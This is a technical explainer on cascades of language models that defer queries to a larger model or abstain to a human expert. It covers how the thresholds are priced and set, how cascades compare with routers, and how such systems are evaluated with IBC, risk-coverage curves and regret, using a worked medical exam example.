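# Learning when a language model should defer to a larger model or abstain to a human expert

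## How a cascade of models and a human expert works

A language model cascade is a system that tries cheap sources of answers before expensive ones. A small language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) takes every query first. If its answer looks unreliable, a larger, more expensive model answers the query from scratch. If that answer also looks unreliable, the query goes to a human expert. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) name customer support and healthcare among the fields where models and human experts already share the work, in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*

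The cascade runs from the cheapest option to the most expensive. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared twelve commercial models and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per token (word fragment) of input as the small model GPT-J. Those prices are from March 2023 and both models are long out of date, but a difference that large is a good reason not to send every query to the best model. Expert time is also scarce, so a query sent for review may have to wait behind earlier ones. The operator therefore needs a rule for judging, without knowing the right answer, whether the current answer is good enough to send out.

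### One exam question, three tiers

A multiple-choice medical exam might ask which of rifampicin, carbamazepine, phenobarbital and metronidazole strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. The answer is metronidazole; the other three weaken warfarin's effect. The numbers that follow are invented.

The cheap base model answers first and picks rifampicin. The system then assigns that answer a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. One way to get this number is to have the model answer several times and count how often the answers agree. Suppose the confidence is 0.55. The operator has set a deferral threshold of 0.80, so the system withholds rifampicin and passes the query to the more expensive large model, a step called deferral. The large model picks metronidazole with a confidence of 0.90. This is above the operator's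 abstention threshold of 0.70, so the user receives metronidazole as an accepted answer, without human review. Had the confidence been 0.62, the system would have abstained, which means that it would have returned neither model's answer and a pharmacist would have answered instead.

The generic rule has three steps:

1. The base model answers. If its confidence exceeds the deferral threshold, the system returns that answer.
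2. If not, the large model answers the query.
3. If the confidence in the last answer falls below the abstention threshold, the system returns no answer and the query goes to the expert. Otherwise the last answer goes out.

If the deferral threshold is 0.80 and the abstention threshold is 0.70, any base model answer that avoids deferral also clears the abstention threshold, so the system can abstain only on the large model's answers.

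The cascade depends on its confidence numbers being calibrated, which means, for example, that nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right. Calibration also refers to the fitting step that turns a model's raw scores into such numbers. Without calibration, the cascade can send out wrong answers unnoticed. If the base model had picked rifampicin with a confidence of 0.85, its wrong answer would have gone out without the large model or the pharmacist seeing the question.

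Suppose the system receives 1,000 such questions. It accepts the base model's answers to 600 and defers the other 400 to the large model, then accepts 250 of the large model's answers and abstains on 150. Coverage, the share of queries that the models answer without the expert, is 85%. If 34 of the 850 accepted answers are wrong, the error rate is 4% among accepted answers but 3.4% across all queries. The system risk, or average loss per query, is this 3.4% plus the average price per query of model calls and abstentions. The best thresholds minimize this risk, so they depend on the prices.

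### Cascades and routers

A cascade decides whether to defer after a model has answered, whereas a router uses only the query to choose which model to send it to. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of both methods, describes RouteLLM, a router trained on human preference data to predict whether a strong model's answer would beat a weak one's. Such a router might learn that small models do badly on drug interactions and send the warfarin question directly to the large model. But it could not take into account that the base model gave three different answers in five attempts at this question.

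The cascade pays for that extra information. In the two-model set-up of Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, a deferred query costs the price of both models, so the average cost per query is

cost of base model + (share of queries deferred × cost of large model).

If a call to the base model costs 1 unit and a call to the large model costs 10, a cascade that defers 40% of queries costs an average of 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units per query, compared with 10 for always using the large model. A router that sent the same 40% to the large model would average 4.6 units, because it wouldn't run the base model on those queries. Ignoring the cost of computing the confidence, the cascade is cheaper than the large model alone as long as it defers fewer than 90% of queries.

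*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a router can choose from a broad pool of models but cannot revise its choice once an answer arrives. An ordinary cascade can reconsider the answer, but it has to use the next model on its list. Moslem and Kelleher describe a hybrid, cascade routing, that picks the most promising model afresh at every step and can skip or reorder models.

Gupta and colleagues use "defer" to mean passing a query to the larger model. Saketos and colleagues, like most of the literature on "learning to defer", use it to mean sending a query to a human, which the warfarin example calls abstention. The system Saketos and colleagues describe has only two tiers, one model and a pool of experts.

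### From the reject option to the language model cascade

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for machines that recognise written characters, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between the error rate and the rejection rate. Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold. According to Gupta and colleagues, this is still hard to beat as a deferral rule for classification tasks. It is harder to apply to longer generated text, because a model produces a sequence of probabilities, one per token. Selective classification, for which El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a theoretical foundation in 2010, treats the same choice as a trade-off between coverage (the share of cases answered) and accuracy on those cases.

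Chow's machine rejects a case and the story ends there. In practice somebody still has to decide it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, made that somebody part of the problem. Write *s* = 1 when the model passes a case on and *s* = 0 when it answers. The older approach, rejection learning, minimises the sum over all cases of

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × a fixed penalty,

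and learning to defer minimises

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × expert's loss on that case.

Under the new objective, a model with low confidence should still answer if the expert is likely to do worse, and a model with fairly high confidence should defer where the expert is excellent. Madras and colleagues also proved that suitable penalties make the two objectives equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it is for an expert who is never wrong.

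Such an objective is hard to train on because the loss jumps whenever a decision flips. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replaced it with a smooth loss that generalises the cross-entropy loss standard in machine learning. The new loss is consistent, meaning roughly that minimising it with enough data leads to the best rule for the original loss. Their method learns a classifier and a "rejector" together and needs only samples of the expert's decisions. Later work, described in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), covers several experts and regression. However, someone who rents a language model usually cannot retrain it along with a rejector. Cascades are therefore closer to what Saketos and colleagues call post-hoc approaches, which take the model as given and learn only when to hand over.

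Cascades came from computer vision, where researchers had used them since at least 2001 to spend little computation on easy images. FrugalGPT, by Chen and colleagues, applied the idea to commercial language models. In its main example, the task was to read financial headlines and identify which way the gold price was going. GPT-J answered first, and a small separate model scored the answer. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade returned that answer. Otherwise J1-L, a mid-priced model, answered, and the cascade returned its answer if the score was above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the remaining headlines. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right. This also means that deferral can replace a right answer with a wrong one. FrugalGPT had no human tier, so when a headline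 reached GPT-4, the cascade returned whatever answer GPT-4 gave.

In 2025, Fanconi and van der Schaar combined deferral to a larger model with abstention to a human expert in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Their system has a base model, a large model and a human expert. It uses a single measure of risk that penalizes errors, computation and abstentions, and it keeps adjusting its thresholds in response to the expert's answers. On general and medical multiple-choice questions, the cascade did better than either model alone in most cases. Later that year, Hou, Park and colleagues arrived at a similar design for telecommunications, with a small model at the network's edge, a larger one in the cloud and human experts backing up both.

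Fanconi and van der Schaar use the generic deferral rule but a different abstention rule. Each answer gets a confidence, which is the estimated probability that it is correct, and an uncertainty, which is the standard deviation around that estimate. The system abstains when the uncertainty is too large, whatever the confidence. A base answer with high confidence and high uncertainty therefore goes directly to the human, bypassing the large model. The rule also sets no minimum for the large model's confidence, as a plain confidence threshold would, so an answer with an estimated 30% chance of being correct would go to the user if the uncertainty were low enough.

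### Why learn the thresholds in use

An operator who has fitted the thresholds on questions with known answers needs to refit them when conditions change. If the exam service gets mostly anatomy questions in spring and mostly pharmacology in autumn, a cut-off that suited the spring may let through too many errors in autumn. Moslem and Kelleher call this distribution shift, and they found that few published routing methods had been tested against it. They also describe how a router becomes outdated when a provider updates, adds or withdraws a model. A score of 0.80 from a new version may not mean the same as 0.80 from the old one. If the large model becomes half as expensive, the operator should raise the deferral threshold so that more questions go to it.

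The other reason is that labelled data, meaning questions with known right answers, are scarce at launch. Chen and colleagues fitted their cascades on existing datasets, one of which had 10,000 headlines. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) observes that routing methods tend to assume substantial records of how each model does on each kind of query. A new hospital service will not have these records. Fanconi and van der Schaar use only about 100 labelled examples for the initial calibration. Saketos and colleagues start with none and learn everything about the model's accuracy from expert reviews.

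Moslem and Kelleher conclude that existing cascades stay fixed once deployed, and that the methods that do adapt use only the query, not the answer. That seems about right for the field as a whole, but Fanconi and van der Schaar's system is already an exception.

When a system learns in use, the right answer becomes known only for queries sent to the expert, a problem called selective feedback. When the system accepts an answer such as metronidazole or rifampicin, nobody reports whether it was right. An audit, in which a human reviews a random sample of accepted answers, would provide this missing feedback but take more expert time. To judge how well a system learns under these conditions, theorists use regret, which is the loss the system accumulates beyond that of a stated comparison policy. Saketos and colleagues compare against the best possible policy for someone who knew from the start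 how accurate the model is at each confidence level.

The analysis also assumes that confidence levels and the correctness of answers come from one fixed distribution. It therefore addresses the shortage of labels at launch, but not a task mix that changes over time.

### Right answers and infallible experts

Most of this work simplifies by treating every answer as either right or wrong. This suits multiple-choice exams and mathematics problems with a single solution, but it is much less suitable for a letter to a patient that gets the diagnosis right and omits a side effect. Gupta and colleagues allow a graded measure of quality instead, but then confidence can no longer be defined simply as the probability of being correct.

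Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right, so the system can use the expert's answer both to settle the query and as a label to learn from. The system also has no need to learn how accurate the expert is, though the penalty for asking still varies with the number of queries already waiting. The assumption rules out cases like one described by Madras and colleagues, in which a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment and hands them to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. The model should have answered those cases itself, despite its uncertainty.

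## Pricing errors, model calls and expert time

The exam service in the earlier example received 1,000 questions, sent out 34 wrong answers, called the large model 400 times and referred 150 questions to a pharmacist. Suppose a stricter abstention threshold would cut the wrong answers to 20 but raise the referrals to 250. The pharmacist would do 100 extra reviews to avoid 14 errors, or about seven reviews per error. Whether the change is worth making depends on the cost of a review relative to the cost of an error.

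System risk puts errors, model calls and reviews on one scale. Fanconi and van der Schaar define it as

system risk = P(error and no abstention) + λc × E[cost] + λa × P(abstention),

where P is a probability and E an average over queries. A wrong answer that reaches the user counts as 1. The weight λc converts the cost of running models into the same unit, and λa is the price of one abstention. If λa is 0.1, ten abstentions weigh as much as one wrong answer. The first term leaves out the expert's own mistakes, so an operator with a fallible expert has to include them in λa.

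Suppose a call to the large model costs 0.02 and an abstention costs 0.25. The exam service then has a system risk of 0.034 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0795, excluding the cost of the base model, which runs on every question. The stricter threshold would raise the risk to 0.0905, so the current threshold is better. If an abstention cost only 0.10, the stricter threshold would have the lower risk, 0.053 compared with 0.057.

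### Where the prices come from

For the cost of a model call, Fanconi and van der Schaar use

cost = *s* × (*t*in + ρ × *t*out),

where *s* is the model's size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), *t*in and *t*out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and ρ is the price of an output token relative to an input token. They set ρ to 5, the ratio in Anthropic's price list at the time. A 200-token question with a 300-token answer then costs 1,700 units on a model with 1 billion parameters and 13,600 units on one with 8 billion.

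The formula is useful for comparing open models on one's own hardware, but it is only a rough guide to what a provider charges, so an operator who rents models should use the billed prices instead. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reports public prices collected in May 2026. Llama 3.1-8B cost the same for input and output tokens, which makes ρ equal to 1, and its input tokens cost twice as much as those of GPT-oss-20B, a larger model.

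The operator divides each cost by the cost of an error to get its price. Suppose a wrong answer costs the exam service $10 in refunds and corrections. A pharmacist who earns $60 an hour and spends two minutes on a question costs $2, or 0.20 of an error. If the pharmacist gets 5% of these questions wrong, that adds 0.05 and brings the price of an abstention to 0.25. A single figure is a simplification, since experts do better on some cases than others. A large-model call that costs 20 cents has a price of 0.02.

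Twenty cents is a lot for one call. It would buy 20,000 output tokens from GPT-4o, the most expensive model in Bouchard's list. On each of the five benchmarks Bouchard used, the most accurate model cost at most about 0.15 cents per query. If an error costs $10, the price of such a call is 0.00015 of an error, so the call is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by even 0.02 percentage points. Saving tokens is therefore a weak reason to run a cascade for a service with expensive errors and short answers. A price like 0.02 of an error, or twenty cents, makes sense if the large model reasons at length, keeps the user waiting or has limited capacity.

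Many operators will know their capacity better than the cost of an error. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, use the standard result from constrained optimisation that, under mild conditions, a cap on the share of deferred queries is equivalent to a fixed price per deferral. The same reasoning works for experts, so if the pharmacist can take only 150 questions in 1,000, the operator can raise the price of abstention until the rule sends 150. Economists call the resulting price a shadow price. Here it measures how much one more review would reduce the rest of the loss, so the operator can also use it to judge whether more pharmacist time is worth buying.

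If the operator states no prices and lets a model decide when to escalate, the model's decisions imply a price that nobody chose. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that the implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two models from the same family, differed by 38 percentage points. Stating the costs and letting the models reason for longer brought their decisions close to the optimum, at least on yes-or-no prediction tasks. This leaves open who should choose the prices, because the operator who pays the pharmacist is usually not the person harmed by a wrong answer.

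### Chow's rule as a comparison of two prices

With one model and one expert, the operator has two options for each answer. If the model's confidence is *p* and the confidence is calibrated, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Accepting it therefore costs 1 − *p* on average, and abstaining costs *cH*, the price of the human expert. The operator should abstain when

1 − *p* > *cH*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *cH*.

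This is Chow's rule with the threshold derived from the expert's price. An expert price of 0.25 gives an abstention threshold of 0.75. The threshold of 0.70 in the warfarin example implied a price of 0.30.

Choosing the cheaper option for each query also minimises the average cost over all queries, provided that one decision doesn't change the price of the next. A queue for the expert, as in the system of Saketos and colleagues, violates this condition. The rule also needs calibrated confidence scores. If only 60% of the answers with confidence 0.80 are right, the expected cost of accepting one is 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the operator should have paid 0.25 for the pharmacist.

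### Working backwards through three tiers

Placing a large model between the base model and the expert complicates the first decision, because the value of deferring depends on what the system will do with the large model's answer. The solution is to work backward from the last decision, which is whether to accept that answer or send the question to the expert.

Once the large model has answered with confidence *pL*, the operator has already paid for the call, so its price no longer matters. Chow's rule then applies, and the system abstains if 1 − *pL* exceeds *cH*. The expected loss from this point is min(1 − *pL*, *cH*).

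Now go back to the base model's answer, with confidence *pB*. The system can do one of three things:

- accept the answer, at an expected loss of 1 − *pB*;
- abstain at once, at a loss of *cH*;
- defer, at an expected loss of *cL* + E[min(1 − *pL*, *cH*) given *pB*], where *cL* is the price of a large-model call.

The best rule takes whichever is smallest. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, apply the same backward reasoning to cascades with any number of models. They also price an error at 1, but they have no human tier. They use the reasoning to prove that their loss for training the models and the deferral rule together is consistent, as Mozannar and Sontag's loss is.

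Suppose again that *cL* = 0.02 and *cH* = 0.25, and that a base answer has confidence 0.80. On questions like this, the large model would be 0.95 confident with probability 0.7 and 0.50 confident with probability 0.3. In the first case the system would accept the large model's answer, with an expected loss of 0.05. In the second it would call the pharmacist, with a loss of 0.25. The expected loss from deferring to the large model, including *cL*, is therefore 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.13.

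Suppose the base answer has confidence 0.30, and the large model would be 0.90 confident with probability 0.1 and 0.40 confident with probability 0.9. The expected cost of deferral is then 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.255.

| Base confidence | Accept | Defer | Abstain at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.25 | Defer |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.255 | 0.25 | Abstain at once |

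At 0.80, deferral is worthwhile only because a pharmacist is available. The large model would be right on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 81.5% of these questions, compared with 80% for the base model. Without a pharmacist, deferral would cost 0.02 + 0.185 = 0.205, compared with 0.20 for the base answer, so the system should accept the base answer. With a pharmacist, the system can use the large model's confidence to decide which answers are safe to send out and which need a human. The price of the expert therefore affects the deferral threshold as well as the abstention threshold, and an operator who tunes the two models first and adds the human later can end up with the wrong deferral threshold.

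At 0.30, the large model would spare the pharmacist only one question in ten. Each time, the service would lose 0.10 instead of 0.25, so the saving averages 0.015 per question, less than the 0.02 for the call. If the large model were confident on 14% of these questions instead of 10%, deferral would be the better choice. If the confidence numbers are calibrated, the operator can check this by running both models on a few hundred such questions, without knowing the right answers. Choosing wrongly here would add a loss of only about 0.005 per question, or half a percent of the loss from one error.

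Unlike the generic rule, the priced rule typically has the system abstain when confidence in the base answer is low, defer when it is in the middle and accept when it is high. The system should accept any answer with confidence above 0.98, because deferral costs at least 0.02 even if the large model is never wrong. If the large model behaves as assumed at a confidence of 0.80, the deferral threshold should be between 0.80 and 0.98, higher than the 0.80 that the exam service was using.

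### Prices that leave one tier with all the work

At some prices, the best choice is obvious. The system should send every question to an expert who costs nothing and makes no mistakes, and none to an expert who costs 1 or more, because even an answer that is certainly wrong costs only 1. If the expert costs less than a large-model call, the system should never defer, because abstaining is cheaper than the call alone. If the large model is free and at least as accurate as the base model at every level of base confidence, the system can drop the base model and send every question to the large one.

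Fanconi and van der Schaar list this sensitivity among the limitations of their system. In their experiments with threshold updates, they set λc to 0.00001 and λa to 0.1, which they say was to avoid trivial solutions. These settings are reasonable for testing a method, but they don't come from any workplace and are close to one of the trivial cases. The 300-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model cost 13,600 units, or 0.136 at this λc, compared with 0.1 for a human expert. For a 200-token question, the large model becomes more expensive than the expert once its answer exceeds 210 tokens. Answers of that length would not be surprising, because the models in these experiments reasoned step by step before answering.

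There is a further problem in the version of the paper that Fanconi and van der Schaar presented at a 2025 workshop. The loss that they minimise when they update the thresholds is

1 − E[correct] + λc × E[cost] + λa × P(abstention),

and only answers from the models count towards E[correct]. An abstained query therefore incurs the full loss of 1 for a missing correct answer plus 0.1 for the abstention. At a price of 1.1, abstention is never worthwhile. Their definition of system risk charges 0.1 for the same event. They use the same loss for the single models that they compare with the cascade, so the comparison is even-handed, but it is weak evidence about a service in which a review costs a tenth of an error.

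### When a cascade pays at all

A cascade should outperform simpler systems, including one that uses only the large model and the expert. Suppose the exam service accepts 60% of the base model's answers and 3% of those are wrong, for an average loss of 0.03 per accepted answer. On the same questions, the large model's average loss would have been 0.04, with 0.02 from errors and abstentions and 0.02 from the call. The base model therefore saves 0.01 per accepted answer, or 0.006 per question overall. If a base call costs more than 0.006, the service should drop the base model.

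A router is a harder rival, because it spares the operator the cost of base answers that a cascade would throw away.

Bouchard compared the two with eight models from five providers, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), TriviaQA (trivia), MATH (competition problems), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Bouchard split each benchmark in half at random 50 times, tuned every method on one half and tested it on the other. The cascades calculated confidence from a model's next-token probabilities. For each budget, Bouchard picked the best pair of models and the best threshold.

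The router was deliberately simple. A small free program turned each question into 384 numbers, and a basic statistical model used those numbers to predict how likely each language model was to answer correctly. The router then picked the model with the best balance of predicted accuracy and average cost.

In the results below, gain measures how far a method beats a random mix of the cheapest and the most accurate model, across all budgets. The saving is how much less it costs to reach 90% of the top accuracy with the method than to always use the most accurate model.

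| Benchmark | Gain, best cascade pair | Gain, router | Saving, best cascade pair | Saving, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.360 | 0.393 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA | 0.316 | 0.219 | 74.5% | 59.9% |
| MATH | 0.393 | 0.394 | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA | 0.158 | 0.193 | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.329 | 0.365 | 56.1% | 64.9% |

The router had the higher gain on four of the five benchmarks, though its lead on MATH was effectively a tie. To find out why, Bouchard built a cascade that used the router's predictions in place of the base model's confidence, and it did worse than the ordinary cascade on four of the five benchmarks. The router's predictions were therefore mostly less informative than the base model's confidence, and the router came out ahead because the operator avoided paying for a base answer to questions that went straight to a larger model. This saving probably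 doesn't fully explain the result on SimpleQA, where the base model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying questions that it would get wrong and a costlier model would get right. On TriviaQA, the router's predictions were close to guesswork, and the cascade won easily.

Bouchard presents the router as a diagnostic tool, and the comparison includes only token costs and has no human tier. If a human review costs $2 and a base call costs a small fraction of a cent, the cost of the base call matters far less than having better information about which answers are wrong. That would favour the cascade on most of these benchmarks, although the comparison did not test this.

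A cascade that ran through all the worthwhile models in order of cost did worse than the best pair of models on every benchmark. On MMLU, for example, it saved 59.3%, compared with 73.7% for the best pair. In another test, with nine ways of scoring confidence, allowing a third model changed average accuracy by between −2.24 and +0.43 percentage points. An operator with two models and an expert probably has little to gain from adding a third model.

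### When the base model's confidence is enough

The three-tier rule requires a forecast of how the large model will do on a question it hasn't yet received. A plain deferral threshold makes no such forecast and relies on the base model's confidence alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when that is good enough, for two models and no expert. The best possible rule defers when

P(large model is right) − P(base model is right) > price of the call.

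A threshold on base confidence can match this rule if the gain from deferring rises as the base model's confidence falls. This holds, for example, when the large model is equally accurate on every question.

Deferring whenever the base model's confidence falls below a threshold fails if the large model is a specialist. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of being right on an anatomy question and the large model 55%, while their chances on a pharmacology question are 60% and 95%. Deferring raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.05 on the anatomy question and 0.35 on the pharmacology question. If a call costs 0.10, the system should defer only the pharmacology question, but any threshold that defers it also defers the anatomy question. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify two more problem cases. With badly labelled data, both models may be at chance level on the same queries, so deferring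 them wastes money. When the queries change after training, the base model's confidence may stop matching its accuracy. In all three settings, they got better results by training a small extra model to estimate the difference between the two models.

Bouchard's data suggest that the ordering condition roughly holds for general-purpose language models. In one representative model pair per benchmark, the average benefit of deferring fell as base confidence rose, over at least 90% of the confidence range. Even so, a confidence threshold can be poor at picking which individual questions to defer. One measure of this is the probability that a question the larger model would rescue has lower base confidence than one it wouldn't, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on MMLU, but between 0.49 and 0.57 on the other three benchmarks.

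Training a predictor on the difference between the models, an approach similar to that of Jitkrittum and colleagues, barely helped. Bouchard compared this predictor with one that used the same token probabilities to predict whether the base model was correct. Their scores were within 0.01 of each other on four benchmarks, but on SimpleQA the difference predictor raised the score from 0.45 to 0.53. On hard mathematics, obscure facts and code, the base model's token probabilities seem to carry little information about where a larger model would help, whichever predictor uses them.

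## Measuring whether a cascade works

An operator with two models can trade accuracy against cost by choosing between them at random, without confidence scores. Suppose the base model gets 60% of questions right at a cost of 1 unit each, and the large model gets 80% right at a cost of 10. If the operator flips a coin to pick the model for each question, the average accuracy is 70% and the average cost is 5.5 units. Biasing the coin changes the mix, but on a plot of accuracy against cost, every mix lies on the straight line between the two models. A cascade has to land above this line to justify computing confidence scores. Bouchard's comparison of cascades and routers measured gains against the same kind of random mix.

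Suppose a cascade defers 40% of the questions, which brings its average cost to 5 units, and gets 75% right. A random mix at that cost would get 68.9% right, so the cascade is about 6 points above the line.

Gupta and colleagues use a related plot, the deferral curve, which shows quality against the share of queries deferred. The area under the curve measures how well a confidence score selects queries to defer. However, the plot leaves out the cost of running the base model on queries that are then deferred. The possible range of the area also differs between datasets, so comparing areas across datasets is not very informative.

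### Incremental benefit per cost

Fanconi and van der Schaar express a cascade's advantage as a slope. They take the measure, incremental benefit per cost (IBC), from *AutoMix* (2023), a paper on combining small and large language models:

IBC = (accuracy − base model's accuracy) / (cost − base model's cost).

In the example, the cascade gains 15 points for 4 extra units, an IBC of 3.75. The large model gains 20 points for 9 extra units, an IBC of 2.22, which is also the slope of the random-mixing line. The relative gain is

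ΔIBC = (3.75 − 2.22) / 2.22 ≈ 69%.

A cascade on the line has a ΔIBC of zero, but one with useless confidence scores falls below the line. If the system deferred 40% of the questions at random, it would get 68% right at a cost of 5, for an IBC of 2 and a ΔIBC of −10%. The ΔIBC is negative because the system runs the base model on every question and then discards 40% of its answers. In general, a useless score gives a ΔIBC of minus the base model's cost divided by the large model's cost, or lower if computing the score adds to the cost.

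One of Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascades used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. If both models write answers of the same length, a useless score would give a ΔIBC of −21%. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the base model checked its own answers in four ways, and the calibrated scores gave a ΔIBC between −24% and −27%. The scores therefore seem to have carried almost no information about which questions to defer. On ARC2-Easy, a set of school science questions, the large model checked the base model's answers instead, and ΔIBC was between 171% and 258%.

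These figures measure the quality of the confidence scores more than the performance of a finished cascade, because Fanconi and van der Schaar's system deferred at random in this test, with a probability that depended on the base model's confidence. Deferring whenever confidence fell below a threshold would probably do better at the same cost.

The price gap between the models also affects the result. *AutoMix* assumes in its main experiments that the large model costs 60 to 200 times as much as the small one, so the small model's discarded answers add almost nothing to the total cost. The gains were already good on many datasets when the large model cost 10 times as much.

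A cascade can have a high ΔIBC and still gain very little. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested cascades that mark school mathematics for Khan Academy, an educational non-profit. Each model decided whether a student's conversation with a chatbot met a marking criterion. There were 2,100 such decisions, and Burleigh took the majority view of three experts as the truth. The small model stated its confidence with each decision, and the cascade deferred to a large model from the same company if that confidence fell below a threshold.

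About 75% of the correct decisions were negative, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 75% accurate. Burleigh therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Burleigh does not report ΔIBC, but the approximate values below follow from Burleigh's kappas and costs.

| Models | Deferred | Kappa: small, cascade, large | ΔIBC |
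|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | 560% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 13% | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | 360% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | 90% |

The Gemini cascade has four times the ΔIBC of the GPT cascade, but it closed only about 60% of the gap between its small and large models, while the GPT cascade closed over 90%. The Gemini cascade's ΔIBC is higher because it achieved a modest improvement with very few calls to the large model.

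Whether to use the large model more often depends on how serious an error is relative to a large-model call. In the invented example, the cascade makes 5 more errors per 100 questions than the large model and saves 5 units per question. Its system risk is lower only if a unit counts as more than 0.01 of an error, or a large-model call as more than 0.1. The exam service counts a call as 0.02 of an error, so the large model alone would be the better choice, even though the cascade has a ΔIBC of 69%.

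### Accuracy on accepted answers and accuracy overall

IBC does not account for a human expert. The usual tool for studying abstention is the risk-coverage curve. An evaluator accepts answers whose confidence is above a threshold and plots the error rate among them against coverage. "Risk" here means this error rate, not system risk. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and traces out the rest of the curve.

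The exam service from the earlier examples had an error rate of 4% at 85% coverage. With the stricter threshold, it made 20 errors on 750 accepted answers, an error rate of 2.7% at 75% coverage. If the confidence scores were useless, the curve would be flat, because abstaining at random leaves the error rate among accepted answers unchanged. Even a perfectly calibrated system can have a flat curve, for example if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time.

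Almost any system with informative confidence scores can improve its accuracy on accepted answers by accepting fewer of them. A claim of 99% accuracy therefore means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions where the system's answer is accepted, and a fair comparison of two systems holds coverage fixed. Even then, a curve of accuracy against coverage doesn't measure what happens after a question goes to the expert.

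For the whole system, the calculation is

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on accepted answers + (1 − coverage) × expert's accuracy on the rest.

Suppose the models answer 60% of queries with 95% accuracy, and the expert answers the other 40% with 92% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 93.8%. If the operator raises the threshold until the models answer only 20% of queries, at 99% accuracy, and the expert is still 92% accurate on the rest, overall accuracy falls to 93.4% and the expert has twice as much work. The headline figure, the models' accuracy on the queries they answer, still rises by four points.

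To tell whether the expert helped, the evaluator needs to know not only the system's overall accuracy but also how accurate the models would have been on the queries they passed to the expert. If the models would have been 85% accurate on those queries, the system would have reached 91% overall without the expert, so the expert added 2.8 points. If they would have been 94% accurate, the expert made the system worse. On a benchmark, the evaluator can easily check this by scoring the models' withheld answers too. In deployment, the operator has to store those answers and find a way to judge them without assuming the expert is right.

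### Regret and what to compare with

A system that learns its thresholds in use will make some bad decisions while it learns. Regret measures the cost of these decisions:

regret after *T* queries = system's total loss − comparison policy's total loss on the same queries.

Suppose a learning cascade averages a loss of 0.15 per query over 1,000 queries, for a total of 150. If the best fixed thresholds would have averaged 0.13, for a total of 130, the regret is the difference, 20.

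The meaning of regret depends on the comparison policy. In *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study a small model on a device that can send images or other data to a larger model on a server. They compare their learning method with the fixed pair of thresholds that has the lowest expected total loss. Nobody could know this pair in advance, but because it never changes, a system that adapts could beat it and have negative regret if the mix of questions changes during the year.

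Saketos and colleagues measure regret against a stronger baseline, the optimal policy for someone who knows the model's true accuracy at every confidence level. This policy's threshold can change with the length of the expert's queue and the time remaining. No policy can do better in their mathematical model, so expected regret is never negative.

Both rival policies use the same confidence scores as the learner. If those scores are useless, the rivals also do badly, and a learner could have almost no regret while giving poor service. Regret measures only the extra loss from not knowing the right policy at the start, so an evaluator also needs the average loss to judge the service. In the setting of Moothedath and colleagues, even the average loss can be misleading, because they treat the larger model's answer as the truth and so count none of its mistakes.

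Theorists care most about how fast regret grows with the number of queries. If a system's loss is 0.02 higher than its rival's on every query, its regret grows linearly. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of queries, so the average excess loss per query shrinks towards zero. The table compares three sublinear rates with this linear one, using natural logarithms.

| Queries (*T*) | log *T* | √*T* | *T*^(2/3) | 0.02 × *T* |
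|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 464 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

When the number of queries *T* rises a hundredfold, √*T* rises tenfold and log *T* rises by less than 5. After a million queries, regret of √*T* averages 0.001 per query. Saketos and colleagues prove that regret grows logarithmically when each confidence level is clearly on one side of the decision boundary, and roughly as √*T* in the worst case. Moothedath and colleagues prove that it grows as *T*^(2/3). These rates can't be used to rank the two methods, because the comparison policies and the feedback differ.

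The rates also omit constant factors, which can matter more than the rate over the life of a service. For example, 100 × log *T* is larger than √*T* until *T* reaches about two million.

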